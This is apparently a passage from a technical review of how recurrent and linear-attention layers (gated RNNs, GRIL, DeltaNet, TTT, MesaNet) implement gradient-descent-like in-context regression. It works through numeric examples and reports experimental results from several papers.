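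Zucchet and colleagues get around the squashing functions by shrinking the signals and magnifying the result, as in the approximation of multiplication without gates. Tanh leaves small signals almost unchanged. The sigmoid function that keeps a gate between 0 and 1 is also almost linear for small signals, but its output is centered on ½ instead of 0. Extra units whose gates stay at ½ reproduce the contribution of this ½, so the readout can subtract it. The LSTM therefore only approximates linear attention, and the approximation improves as the weights shrink.

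A GRU can multiply a new candidate by another signal from the input only through its update gate z, which also determines how much of the old state survives. If z has to carry the target y, a value of 0.2 keeps 80% of the running total, whereas a value of 0.6 keeps only 40%, so the size of each new target would determine how much the unit forgets of the earlier ones. Adding layers doesn't help, because if a second GRU layer tried to multiply the stored total by the query, its own previous state would mix into the result in the same way.

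This argument concerns a direct implementation of linear attention. It doesn't mean that GRUs can't learn in context, since Petrov and colleagues compiled in-context programs into them.

Zucchet and colleagues also checked two newer designs. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) has gating only after its recurrence, so it needs two layers, and the first layer's output gating acts as the second layer's input gating. Mamba, a 2023 recurrent layer in which the current item determines what the layer writes to its state, needs only one layer.

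### What the trained networks learned

In their first experiment, Zucchet and colleagues trained a gated recurrent network to imitate a linear attention layer with random weights. The items had four entries and the network had 100 hidden units. After nearly a million training steps, its loss was about 0.00000005.

Many of the trained weights had become zero, so the team could remove 86 of the 100 hidden units without changing the function. Of the 14 that remained, ten had a decay factor of 1 and four had a decay factor of 0. These counts match the compact construction for d = 4, which needs 4 × 5/2 = 10 memory units and 4 query units. A linear transformation of the ten memory units recovered the attention layer's stored products almost perfectly, and a linear transformation of the other four units did the same for the queries.

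A low loss shows agreement only on inputs like those in training, so the team also compared the two functions algebraically. Both layers only add and multiply, so their response to a single item is a polynomial. The two polynomials' coefficients differed by a relative distance of 0.0004. Since a polynomial's coefficients determine its value everywhere, this agreement extends beyond the training data.

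This network had learned to copy a given attention layer and had not been trained on regression. In the more important experiment, the team left out the attention layer and trained the same kind of network directly on in-context regression, using 12 noise-free examples of a random linear function with three inputs and three outputs. Its final loss was 0.0945, almost the same as the 0.0947 of the best possible single gradient step from zero.

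The coefficients point to the same algorithm. If the network receives a single item, that item serves as both example and query, and a gradient step should give

η y₁(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)

for the first output. Only three coefficients should therefore differ from zero, and all three should equal the learning rate. For T examples and dₓ inputs of this kind, the best rate is 1/(T + dₓ − 1/5), which is 0.0676 here. The trained networks' coefficients averaged 0.0681, 0.0682 and 0.0682 over four training runs. All the others combined had a norm of only 0.006.

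These results support the second of the three claims, that training can find a gradient step. They nearly meet the exact sense of "gradient-like", because the trained network matches the gradient step in the function it computes as well as in its loss. But a single step solves the task poorly. Least squares recovers a noise-free function of three inputs from three examples, whereas the formula for the best learning rate implies that one step still leaves 19% of the initial squared error after 12 examples.

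Spare hidden units made the solution easier to find. The network needed about twice the minimum number to imitate a full-rank attention layer. In the regression task, it reached the loss of a gradient step with around nine memory units and three query units, the number that the low-rank construction requires. Training therefore found a more compressed solution than a general copy of attention, which would take 42 units.

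### Layers in which examples fade

Many recurrent layers used in practice have decay factors between 0 and 1, so older examples lose influence. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, analysed what a Mamba layer learns under these conditions. They proved that training from random weights leads to the update

sₜ = αsₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)β yₜxₜ

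where s is the part of the state that the query multiplies and β is a constant. With N examples, α is 2 to the power −1/N. By the end of the sequence, the first example counts about half as much as the last.

Jiang and colleagues call this a variant of online gradient descent, although the prediction error doesn't appear in it. The connection becomes visible when we write out an exact online step with a learning rate of 1 − α:

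sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)(yₜxₜ − xₜxₜᵀsₜ₋₁)

For independent inputs with a variance of 1, the matrix xₜxₜᵀ is on average the identity matrix. Replacing it with this average gives the Mamba update, apart from the factor β, so the decay does on average what the error correction does in an exact online step. In a single sequence the two updates can differ considerably, because the Mamba update keeps changing a perfect predictor that an exact online step would leave unchanged.

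Jiang and colleagues fixed the decay in advance and trained only the weights and biases that control writing and reading, so the theorem doesn't show that training would produce this decay. Under their assumptions, the loss is at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N) for d inputs, so it falls in proportion to 1/N, as it does for a single batch step.

If the examples are independent, it is better to weight them equally. *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (2024) proves this for H3, a gated recurrent layer that, when nothing decays, imitates linear attention exactly. Unequal weights could be useful if the function changed partway through the sequence. *Gating is Weighting* (Li, Fazel and colleagues, 2025) shows that several layers of linear attention with gates on the stored matrix can implement a weighted form of gradient descent.

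### LSTMs and GRUs take another route

The networks that learned a gradient step were simplified ones without squashing functions. Zucchet and colleagues repeated both experiments with standard LSTMs and GRUs. On the imitation task, the LSTMs did about as badly as the GRUs. One LSTM layer can represent linear attention, which a GRU can't, but training failed to find the construction. Adding input gating to the LRU, however, made it much better at imitating attention.

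The order changed on the regression task, where the GRU did best although it resembles attention least. The test functions had weights with twice the variance used in training. With enough parameters, LSTMs, GRUs and LRUs all did better than one gradient step. Among the LRU variants, resemblance to attention still predicted success well. These variants did much better with input gating and, as on the imitation task, much worse without gates.

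Independent results also show LSTMs and GRUs doing better than a single step. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, trained thirteen architectures on several in-context tasks, including noise-free regression with up to 31 examples. Their inputs and weights were standard normal numbers, for which the best single gradient step leaves an average squared error of d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1) after n examples with d inputs. This gives a benchmark for their results after 31 examples:

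| Network | 10 inputs, best run | 10 inputs, average run | 20 inputs, best run | 20 inputs, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated recurrent network | 0.60 | 3.04 | 8.08 | 15.94 |
| LSTM | 0.17 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 13.79 |
| GRU | 0.08 | 3.03 | 4.94 | 13.52 |
| Best single gradient step (calculated) | 2.62 | 2.62 | 8.08 | 8.08 |

Without any examples, the errors are about 10 and 20. In both cases, the best LSTMs and GRUs had much lower errors than the single gradient step, but the average runs had higher errors. Lee and colleagues found the good results hard to replicate because they occurred with only a few lucky combinations of training settings. With 20 inputs, even the best runs had errors far above the 0.01 that a Llama 2-style transformer achieved.

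The ungated network's best result with 20 inputs equals the benchmark to two decimal places. This is probably a coincidence, because after 15 examples the network's error was 10.96, already lower than the best single step's 11.67. Equal errors would be weak evidence anyway, since different algorithms can have the same average error.

An error below that of the best single gradient step is more informative. Mahankali and colleagues proved that, for inputs like these, multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix doesn't improve on the plain step, so a network with a lower error must be doing something else. It might take several gradient steps, correct its actual errors online, or use a method closer to least squares. Zucchet and colleagues suggested that the nonlinear networks use a more sophisticated mechanism, but didn't identify it.

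One gradient step from zero is therefore a good explanation of what one simplified type of network learns on one task. It doesn't explain the best in-context regression results from standard recurrent networks, and none of these experiments used ordinary training data such as text.

Even the simplified network learned a different algorithm when the task changed. Zucchet and colleagues gave it eight pairs of symbols, then one symbol from a pair, and it had to output the partner. The symbols' codes didn't overlap, so the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀx would have retrieved the right partner every time. But the network instead used one memory unit for each possible answer and stored in it a number identifying that answer's partner. When the query arrived, the output gating computed the squared difference between the query's number and each stored number, and the unit with a difference of zero gave the answer.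 This lookup took far fewer hidden units than linear attention would have needed.

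## Cheaper and multi-step versions using a short input window

The construction of Zucchet and colleagues lets a gated recurrent layer take an exact gradient step, but it needs a very large number of weights, stops after one step, and receives each x already joined to its y. In October 2024, Sushma, Tian and colleagues posted *State-space models can learn in-context by gradient descent*, which proposed a design that avoids these problems. They first presented it as work on state-space models, the family of linear recurrent layers that includes Mamba, and have since revised and retitled the paper. The current version is called GRIL (Gradient-based Recurrent In-context Learner).

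### Three tokens at a time

Suppose the examples arrive as separate tokens: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The write needs the product of y₁ and x₁, but x₁ arrives one step before y₁. The read has a similar problem, because the query comes one token later still. A layer that receives only the current token would have to store x and multiply it by y at the next step, which takes extra recurrent computation.

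GRIL gives the layer a window of three consecutive tokens and moves it forward by two tokens at a time. Each window then contains one complete example and the next query, (xₜ, yₜ, xₜ₊₁), and the layer computes

Zₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + yₜxₜᵀ

ŷₜ₊₁ = β Zₜxₜ₊₁

This is the matrix form of the earlier single-weight recurrence. Z starts at zero, and β = η/t is constant if every task has the same number of examples.

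The two pairs and the query from the earlier example become the tokens 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The windows (1, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 3) bring Z to 8, and with β = 0.1 the prediction is again 2.4. If the window moved one token at a time, it would also cover (2, 2, 3). The layer would then add 4 to Z, the product of the first target and the second input, which come from different pairs.

In the trainable version, the layer has to learn which tokens to multiply. It computes a value v, a key k and a query q for every token in the window, and then adds

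Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ vᵢkⱼᵀ

to its state, where C is a trained 3 × 3 matrix. The gradient step corresponds to a C with a single 1, which pairs the value of the second token with the key of the first. The query comes from the third token.

For inputs and targets with f entries each, this needs on the order of f² parameters rather than the f⁴ that the general gated construction needs, because GRIL updates each of the predictor's f² entries separately.

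The saving is relative to a generic gated network. Linear attention also needs only about f² parameters when it runs as a recurrence, and GRIL with a window of one token is recurrent linear attention. Jiang and colleagues noted that the original design added a local form of self-attention to the state-space model, and that its in-context learning may come from that self-attention. GRIL is therefore better evidence of what a recurrent update can do than of what ordinary recurrent layers do.

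### Further steps by stacking or looping

A second gradient step needs the errors that remain after the first. The layer could compute them by going back over the examples, but for a linear predictor it doesn't have to. For a single weight w, the sum that the step requires is

Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ = Σyᵢxᵢ − wΣxᵢ²

Both sums on the right depend only on the data. A layer that has stored them can work out the gradient at any w.

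Tian and colleagues therefore add a second matrix to the state, Z̃ₜ = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ, which uses the same window and a second version of C. Layer l then performs

Wₗ = Wₗ₋₁ − (η/t)(Z̃ₜWₗ₋₁ − Zₜᵀ)

For the two pairs, Z is 8 and Z̃ is 1 + 4 = 5. The first step moves w from 0 to 0.8. The second step adds 0.1 × (8 − 5 × 0.8) = 0.4, so w becomes 1.2 and the prediction for x = 3 rises from 2.4 to 3.6.

Because every layer applies the same rule to the same two matrices, one layer run repeatedly can replace several layers. The number of steps then doesn't depend on the number of layers. The network needs to process the sequence only once, and each additional step takes about f² operations, regardless of the sequence's length.

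To keep computation this low, the loop updates the query instead of the predictor. It starts with v₀ = x and repeats vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − βZ̃vₖ, and the prediction is βZ times the sum of all the v's. For two steps on the example, v goes from 3 to 1.5, and the prediction is again 0.1 × 8 × (3 + 1.5) = 3.6.

Tian and colleagues did not test the looped version. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a related proof by Gatmiry and colleagues that a looped transformer trained on in-context linear regression performs one gradient step per loop. Each step multiplies the gradient by a matrix that corrects for unequal variances and correlations in the inputs.

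### What training found

To find out whether training reaches the constructed weights, Tian and colleagues started single-layer GRILs from random weights and trained them on noise-free linear functions. These are the losses for 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 10 examples:

| Predictor | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.411 |
| One batch step | 0.207 |
| Trained GRIL | 0.206 |
| Trained GRIL without the window | 0.414 |
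| Trained GRIL without the multiplicative readout | 0.414 |
| Exact least squares | 0.000 |

The trained network matches the gradient step in more than loss. The team also compared individual predictions and sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes when each entry of the query changes. For a linear predictor, the sensitivities are its weights. The network's predictions and sensitivities agreed closely with those of the gradient step, as did its trained input, recurrent and readout parameters. The two also behaved alike on inputs of a different scale from those in training.

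Tian and colleagues report that removing either component roughly doubles the loss. The reduced models did no better than a constant guess of zero, so they had learned nothing useful about the task. These results fit the argument that inner learning needs one multiplication to write and another to read.

The experiments on window size are harder to interpret. Only a window of three tokens reached the loss of a gradient step. The loss was 0.835 with one token, 0.668 with two, and 0.836 with four or five. The longer windows contain the three tokens needed, so a suitable C could ignore the rest, and the team attributes their failure to training. Training must also explain at least part of the short windows' failure, because any of these models could have reached a much lower loss, 0.411, by always predicting zero.

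Training finds the gradient step, but only after the designers have chosen a window and stride that suit the data. Mahankali and colleagues' proof for linear attention suggests that a single layer has few better options than this step.

### When a model beats gradient descent

In the same experiments, some other recurrent layers had lower losses than GRIL. The best single-layer version of DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule to correct its stored predictor after every token, had a loss of 0.154. Tian and colleagues argue that any model that beats one gradient step is implementing something else, so these layers predict better but do not reproduce the algorithm under study.

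The inference is sound as long as the comparison uses the best learning rate, but "something else" can include other forms of gradient descent, as with the LSTMs and GRUs that beat a single step. Tian and colleagues also ran ordinary gradient descent on the task, without a neural network. One pass of online steps over the ten examples gave an error of 0.160, and ten batch steps gave 0.105. DeltaNet's error of 0.154 is close to the online result, which is unsurprising because the layer's update is itself an online step.

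The same criterion also applies to GRIL with several layers. Tian and colleagues compared these models with plain gradient descent, tuning the learning rate of each step, and with GD++, the variant from von Oswald and colleagues that also transforms the inputs:

| Layers or steps | Plain gradient descent | Trained GRIL | GD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 0.132 | 0.111 | 0.088 |
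| 4 | 0.118 | 0.092 | 0.076 |

Tian and colleagues say that stacked layers reproduce multi-step gradient descent, but the trained models outperformed it at every depth, by a margin that grew from 10% at two layers to 22% at four. By their own standard, the stacks had learned something other than plain gradient descent, much as the deeper transformers had. The strong evidence for an exact match is limited to one layer and one step.

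### Recall, language and nonlinear predictors

Tian and colleagues also trained GRIL on tasks that don't come as pairs of inputs and targets. In associative recall, the network reads a long list of keys and values, then returns the value for one key. With sequences of 131,072 tokens and a vocabulary of 30, GRIL was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.5% for Mamba. This result provides little evidence about gradient descent, since the task requires storage and lookup rather than fitting a function.

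The language test used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. All the models had similar sizes and training budgets:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.10 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.77 |
| GRIL with an input-dependent gate | 16.77 |
| TTT-Linear | 17.51 |
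| GRIL without that gate | 17.62 |

GRIL's headline figure is 16.77, ahead of TTT-Linear, whose state is a small model that is trained during the forward pass. The version of GRIL that achieved this changes the initialisation and normalisation, and adds a decay gate that depends on the current token. The analysis of gradient descent doesn't cover this gate. The base model, without these changes, was slightly behind TTT-Linear.

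Both language models used a window of ten tokens that moved one token at a time, so examples and queries no longer lined up neatly. Tian and colleagues ran these tests to see whether the design could still be trained on ordinary data, and it could. They didn't establish whether the resulting models perform gradient steps on text, and they list the dependence on token layout as a limitation.

Another limitation concerns nonlinear predictors. Suppose the predictor is a sigmoid, h(wx), which starts at ½ when w = 0. The gradient of half the summed squared errors is then

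¼(½Σxᵢ − Σyᵢxᵢ)

but GRIL's state contains only Σyᵢxᵢ. Take the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0), for which w should fall, and the pairs (1, 1) and (−2, 0), for which it should rise. The stored sum is 1 in both cases, so nothing computed from that sum alone can give the right direction for both.

Adding a running total of the inputs would fix the first step. In later steps, the gradient contains h(wxᵢ) for each example at the new w, which the layer can't recover from a few sums. Tian and colleagues add a small trained network that approximates the missing part over the range of the training data. In their experiments on sine waves and classification, this roughly matches the behavior of a gradient step but doesn't reproduce it exactly.

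### Gates as weights on the examples

The GRIL construction never forgets an example, whereas many recurrent layers multiply the stored matrix by a gate before each write:

Sₜ = Gₜ ⊙ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

This is gated linear attention, which Li and colleagues use as a common description of layers such as Mamba-2 and the GLA Transformer. In the simplest case, G is a single number g between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. Each gate scales everything stored before it, so by the time of the query, an example has been multiplied by all the gates that came after it:

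ωᵢ = gᵢ₊₁ × gᵢ₊₂ × … × gₙ₊₁

Li and colleagues prove that the layer makes the same prediction as a linear model after one gradient step from w = 0 on the weighted loss Σωᵢ(yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)², with the gradient multiplied by a trained matrix. If the gate is 0.5 when the pair (2, 3) arrives and 1 at the query, the pair (1, 2) counts half. This reduces the total from 8 to 0.5 × 2 + 6 = 7, and at a rate of 0.1 the prediction falls from 2.4 to 2.1.

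A gate therefore lets the layer weight examples differently, which is useful if they come from different functions. Li and colleagues study sequences that contain several tasks, each related to the query's task to a different degree. They show that if the tasks are unrelated to one another and have equally many examples, the best weight for each example is proportional to its task's correlation with the query's task. Plain linear attention weights all examples equally, so it can't do better than the gated layer and generally does worse.

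The result depends on several conditions:

- Each token contains both x and y, so the timing problem doesn't arise. The keys and queries use only x, and the values use only y.
- Special tokens mark where one task ends and the next begins. Without these markers, the trained models did worse.
- With a single number as the gate, the later tasks have to be at least as relevant as the earlier ones. Since no gate exceeds 1, an early example can never count more than a later one.

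The last condition isn't needed if the gates have a separate value for each row of the matrix, because the layer can then store different tasks in different parts of its state. In an experiment with two tasks, where the earlier task was more relevant, a layer with these gates reached the best possible loss, but a layer with single-number gates didn't.

Several gated layers can take several weighted steps, but these are not exact batch steps. When a recurrent layer reaches an example, it has read only the sequence up to that point, so it computes the error with a predictor that lacks the later examples. Without decay, the errors on the two pairs after the first layer are 1.8 and 1.4, whereas a batch learner would have 1.2 and 1.4. The second layer then moves w to 1.26 instead of 1.2, provided it leaves the query out of its sums. GRIL's second matrix avoids this discrepancy.

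Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied functions that drift during the sequence. At each step, the true weights shrink by a factor γ and receive random noise. The layer has one fixed decay factor λ, so it multiplies the weight of an example k steps old by λᵏ. Their analysis suggests that some λ below 1 gives the lowest error, and in two limiting cases with many inputs the best value is γ. This agrees with Li and colleagues' formula, since the correlation between the current function and the one from k steps ago is γᵏ if the overall variance stays constant.

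Experiments with 10 inputs and 100 examples confirmed the advantage of forgetting. Qin and colleagues also replaced the attention in GPT-2, a small language model, with linear attention and trained the model further to classify the sentiment of sentences from worked examples. A decay factor of 0.9 gave higher accuracy than no decay. They attribute this to drift in real-world data, but the rule for what makes a sentence positive doesn't change from one example to the next, so the benefit probably has another cause.

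## Recurrent layers whose update rule is a gradient step

GRIL and the gated networks before it had to learn their gradient step from data. In another family of recurrent layers, designers build the step into the update rule. The state is a small predictor, which the layer trains further on each new item in the sequence. Researchers have built language models with up to a billion weights from such layers, so gradient steps do run inside forward passes on ordinary text, though how much they contribute is harder to establish.

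### Fast weights

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the basic design in 1992. A slow network, with ordinary trained weights, reads the input and computes changes to the weights of a second, fast network at every step. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe these fast weights as the hidden state of a recurrent network, stored as a matrix instead of a list of numbers.

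Each instruction was an outer product of two patterns that the slow network had computed. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this method is formally equivalent to linear attention, with the two patterns as the key k and the value v.

The equivalence also shows that the stored matrix S has limited capacity. Reading S with a stored key kⱼ returns vⱼ(kⱼᵀkⱼ), plus a term vᵢ(kᵢᵀkⱼ) for every other stored pair. These extra terms all disappear only if the keys are at right angles to one another, which is possible for at most d keys with d entries each. In a sequence with more than d keys, some keys must overlap, and reading S with one of them returns a mixture of their values.

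A layer that only adds products also cannot replace a value. If the key 1 comes first with the value 2 and later with the value 5, the layer stores 7. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with the delta rule.

### The delta rule as an online step

The delta rule follows from a squared error on the current pair alone:

Lₜ(S) = ½‖vₜ − Skₜ‖²

The gradient of this loss is −(vₜ − Skₜ)kₜᵀ. One gradient step with rate β, starting from the matrix that the previous item left, gives

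Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The layer reads the value stored for the new key, then writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one, scaled by β. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the new value replaces the old one, so the key 1 ends with the value 5. In DeltaNet, the layer built on this rule, the slow network computes a new β for every token.

With a rate of 0.1, these online steps on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) bring w to 0.72, whereas the batch step gives 0.8. The online result is lower because the predictor already gives 0.4 for the input 2 before the second write, which reduces that write by 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08. In the reverse order, the predictor already gives 0.6 for the input 1, so the second write is reduced by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06, and w ends at 0.74.

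Rearranging the update shows why order matters:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βkₜkₜᵀ) + βvₜkₜᵀ

The bracket removes part of what was stored earlier, but only in the direction of the new key. Each example's contribution is multiplied by the brackets of all later examples, so the last example's contribution is unchanged. If all the keys are at right angles to each other, the brackets remove nothing, and a full pass of online steps equals one batch step. With a single weight there is only one direction, so every input overlaps with every other.

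Each step depends on the previous step's result, which makes training slow on parallel hardware. But the update is linear in S, so many steps can be combined algebraically. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) builds on a 2024 algorithm by Yang and colleagues that uses this property to process chunks of tokens in parallel without changing the result.

### Test-time regression

Many related layers have appeared since, often with their own notation. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, order them by treating each layer as the solution of a regression problem. The layer looks for a function m that maps the stored keys to their values, by reducing

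½ Σᵢ γᵢ‖vᵢ − m(kᵢ)‖²

and its output is m applied to the current query. A designer has three choices: the weights γ on the examples, the kind of function m, and the algorithm that fits it.

Linear attention fits a linear function from keys to values by taking one batch gradient step from zero, with all key-value pairs weighted equally. Least squares would also multiply the result by the inverse of Σkᵢkᵢᵀ, which measures how the keys overlap. Linear attention in effect replaces that matrix with the identity. DeltaNet also fits a linear function, but it takes a gradient step for each pair as it arrives, which gives recent pairs more weight.

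Wang and colleagues also include ordinary softmax attention in the framework, as a nonparametric regression that averages the stored values near the query. A layer's inclusion in the framework is therefore not evidence that it performs gradient descent.

Even a single layer can be described in more than one way. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that linear attention is also online gradient descent on the loss −vᵀSk, which is lower when the output Sk points in the direction of the value v. The gradient is −vkᵀ for every S, so the update doesn't correct an error and the loss has no minimum. According to *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), most existing sequence models use either this dot-product objective or squared error. The difference matters when we ask whether the inner loss explains what a layer does.

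### What each variant changes

The following table applies several update rules to the two pairs, starting from w = 0. The settings are only examples, since a trained layer determines most of them itself.

| Layer | Change to the update | Settings | w after both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Adds products without an error | rate 0.1 | 0.80 |
| DeltaNet | Corrects the current error | rate 0.1 | 0.72 |
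| Gated DeltaNet | Shrinks the state first | rate 0.1, gate 0.5 at the second pair | 0.66 |
| Longhorn | Uses the error that remains after the step | rate 0.1 | 0.56 |
| DeltaNet with momentum, as in Titans | Repeats part of the previous step | rate 0.1, momentum 0.5 | 0.82 |
| MesaNet | Solves for the best w | penalty 1 | 1.33 |

Gated DeltaNet multiplies the stored matrix by a gate between 0 and 1 before each delta step. The delta rule alone erases only what overlaps with the new key, while the gate can clear the whole memory, for example when the subject of a text changes. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate gate for each entry of the key vector.

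Longhorn changes the point at which the layer measures the error. It picks the new S that minimises

‖S − Sₜ₋₁‖² + β‖vₜ − Skₜ‖²

so the error in the update is the one that the new matrix leaves. This is an implicit step, and for a linear predictor it works out as a delta step with the rate β/(1 + β‖k‖²). The denominator prevents overshooting. At a rate of 10, the plain delta rule would send w to 20 and then to −720 on the two pairs. Longhorn's rule gives 1.82 and then 1.51, close to the 1.5 that fits the second pair exactly.

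Test-time training (TTT) layers, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, change the kind of predictor. The state can be a small nonlinear network such as f(k) = Bφ(Ak), with A and B as fast weights. To update it, the layer has to run backpropagation inside the forward pass. With e = v − f(k) as the error and h = φ(Ak), the updates are

B ← B + β e hᵀ

A ← A + β [(Bᵀe) ⊙ φ′(Ak)] kᵀ

The general idea is older than these layers. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* deals with a one-layer fast network, but *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* describes the original proposal as allowing a fast network of any architecture.

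Nonlinear updates can't be combined the way delta steps can, so TTT layers compute the gradients for a group of tokens from the same starting state. A linear predictor ends at 0.8 if both pairs fall in one group, as in a batch step, and at 0.72 if they fall in separate groups. Sun and colleagues found that smaller groups improved their language models but made them slower.

Titans, by Behrouz and colleagues, combines a deep inner network with momentum, which carries a fraction of each step over into the next. In the table, the update for the second pair includes half of the first step of 0.2, which brings w to 0.82 instead of 0.72.

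MesaNet doesn't take gradient steps towards a solution over the course of the sequence. At every token, it solves the regression problem for all the pairs so far. Its state contains two sums,

Gₜ = γₜGₜ₋₁ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Hₜ = γₜHₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜkₜᵀ

and its output is G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where Λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the gates, these are the same two sums that multi-step GRIL stores. For the two pairs with a penalty of 1, the solution is 8/(5 + 1) = 1.33. MesaNet finds (H + Λ)⁻¹q with the conjugate gradient method, which solves linear equations in a series of improving steps. Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *Gated KalmaNet*, also propose a layer that solves a penalised regression online.

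The same solution can come from the delta rule if each write also takes account of the earlier keys. Tumma and colleagues prove this for the update

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)(Pkₜ)ᵀ/(1 + kₜᵀPkₜ)

where P is the inverse of the penalty plus Σkkᵀ over the earlier keys. P is large in directions that the keys have rarely covered and small in directions they have covered well. The update is recursive least squares, an online method that scales each correction by the remaining uncertainty.

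With a penalty of 1, P starts at 1. The pair (1, 2) gives w = 1 and lowers P to ½. The next error is 3 − 2 = 1, which the update multiplies by ⅓, raising w to 1.33. In the reverse order, w goes to 1.2 and then to 1.33 again. The dependence on order therefore came from ignoring curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes in each direction, not from reading the examples one at a time.

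Exact curvature correction is slow to train because each P depends on the previous one in a way that prevents parallel computation. The practical version, Preconditioned DeltaNet, keeps only a running sum of squares for each key entry, which ignores correlations between entries. It also limits how far each entry's scaling factor can move from 1, for example to between ⅔ and 1.5. The resulting update is a modestly adjusted delta rule and remains far from least squares.

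*DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) again uses nonlinear predictors, but without joint backpropagation. The delta rule trains the first matrix, A, to predict v from k and the second, B, to predict the same v from φ(Ak). Each update is a gradient step on that matrix's own loss and doesn't need the other layer's gradient. Together, the two updates are generally not a gradient step on the error of the whole inner network.

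### Exact solutions in language models

If the inner regression is what makes these layers useful, solving it better should produce better language models. The MesaNet experiments are a good test, because the models share one architecture, data order and parameter count, and differ only in the layer that mixes information across tokens. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each model. They criticise several earlier comparisons for using one rate for all. These are results for models with a billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens:

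| Layer | Perplexity on held-out text | In-context recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 10.99 | 39.6% |
| DeltaNet | 11.01 | 40.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.89 | 39.5% |
| MesaNet | 10.83 | 41.8% |

The recall score comes from tasks in which the model has to find facts in the text it has just read. MesaNet leads on both measures, but the differences in perplexity are small. Gated linear attention, which forgets but doesn't correct errors, performs almost the same as DeltaNet, which corrects errors but doesn't forget. Adding a gate to DeltaNet lowered perplexity by 0.12, and solving the regression exactly lowered it by a further 0.06. A transformer of the same size reached 52.3% on recall, well above all of the recurrent models.

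MesaNet achieved its gain with layers that used 30 solver steps per token, and therefore roughly 30 times as much arithmetic as gated linear attention. Stopping the solver once the answer was accurate enough cut the average to about nine steps with no loss in quality.

An earlier version of the layer computed an exact solution but performed much worse. It used recursive least squares and couldn't be trained with forget gates. At 400 million weights, its perplexity was about 3.2 points (23%) higher, which von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues attribute to the missing gates. It minimised the error over all the pairs since the start of the text, which was apparently the wrong objective.

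Curvature correction brought similarly small gains. Tumma and colleagues trained each model with and without it, changing nothing else. The models with 340 million weights saw 15 billion tokens, and those with a billion saw 50 billion:

| Layer and size | WikiText perplexity, without → with | In-context retrieval, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 340M | 29.04 → 29.05 | 22.6% → 23.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 340M | 27.08 → 26.86 | 24.8% → 26.2% |
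| Gated DeltaNet, 1B | 18.05 → 18.01 | 33.9% → 35.0% |
| Kimi Delta Attention, 1B | 17.95 → 17.82 | 34.6% → 34.9% |

The correction improved retrieval in every case but hardly changed perplexity, and it made training about 10% slower. This makes sense if the inner regression mainly helps recall, since predicting most words in a text doesn't require looking up an earlier fact. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues found that attention limited to the last four tokens was competitive on many common reasoning benchmarks, so those benchmarks are weak tests of a layer's memory.

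Better training pairs may matter more than a better solver. *SWGDN* (Song, 2026) keeps the recurrence of a gated delta layer and changes only how the model forms keys and values. Such models usually mix each token with the few before it, using fixed coefficients. *SWGDN* instead uses a small attention window whose weights depend on the content. In models with 340 million parameters, this raised accuracy at retrieving a fact hidden in a long text from 35.0% to 44.9%. Neighbouring key-value pairs also became more similar, and Song suggests that successive writes then act like several gradient steps on the same pair. If so, the model gets some of the benefit of a better solver.

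### When better fitting doesn't help

With nonlinear predictors, the link between inner fitting and performance is weaker still. Li, Han and colleagues tested a TTT layer called LaCT in language models with 0.5 billion weights, trained on 92.5 billion tokens. One version computed each gradient from the latest state, while the other computed every gradient from the initial state, so its gradients did not depend on what the layer had already stored. These versions correspond to online steps and a batch step respectively, except that LaCT also normalises the state.

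The version without error correction found 37.9% of the hidden facts on average across the three retrieval tasks, compared with 28.3% for the version with it. Its lead came entirely from the easiest task, where it scored 90.9% against 44.9%. The version with error correction did better on the two harder tasks, scoring 28.1% against 15.8% and 11.8% against 7.0%.

A separate experiment suggests a reason. Li, Han and colleagues fitted a linear map and a two-layer network to fixed keys and values from a trained transformer. After one pass through the data, which is all a recurrent layer normally gets, the linear map could have the lower error. The two-layer network did better only after more passes. DeltaTTT's separate updates ease this problem. In the same test, it found 50.5% of the hidden facts, compared with 72.4% for full attention, and it trained 65% faster than the LaCT version that uses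 the latest state.

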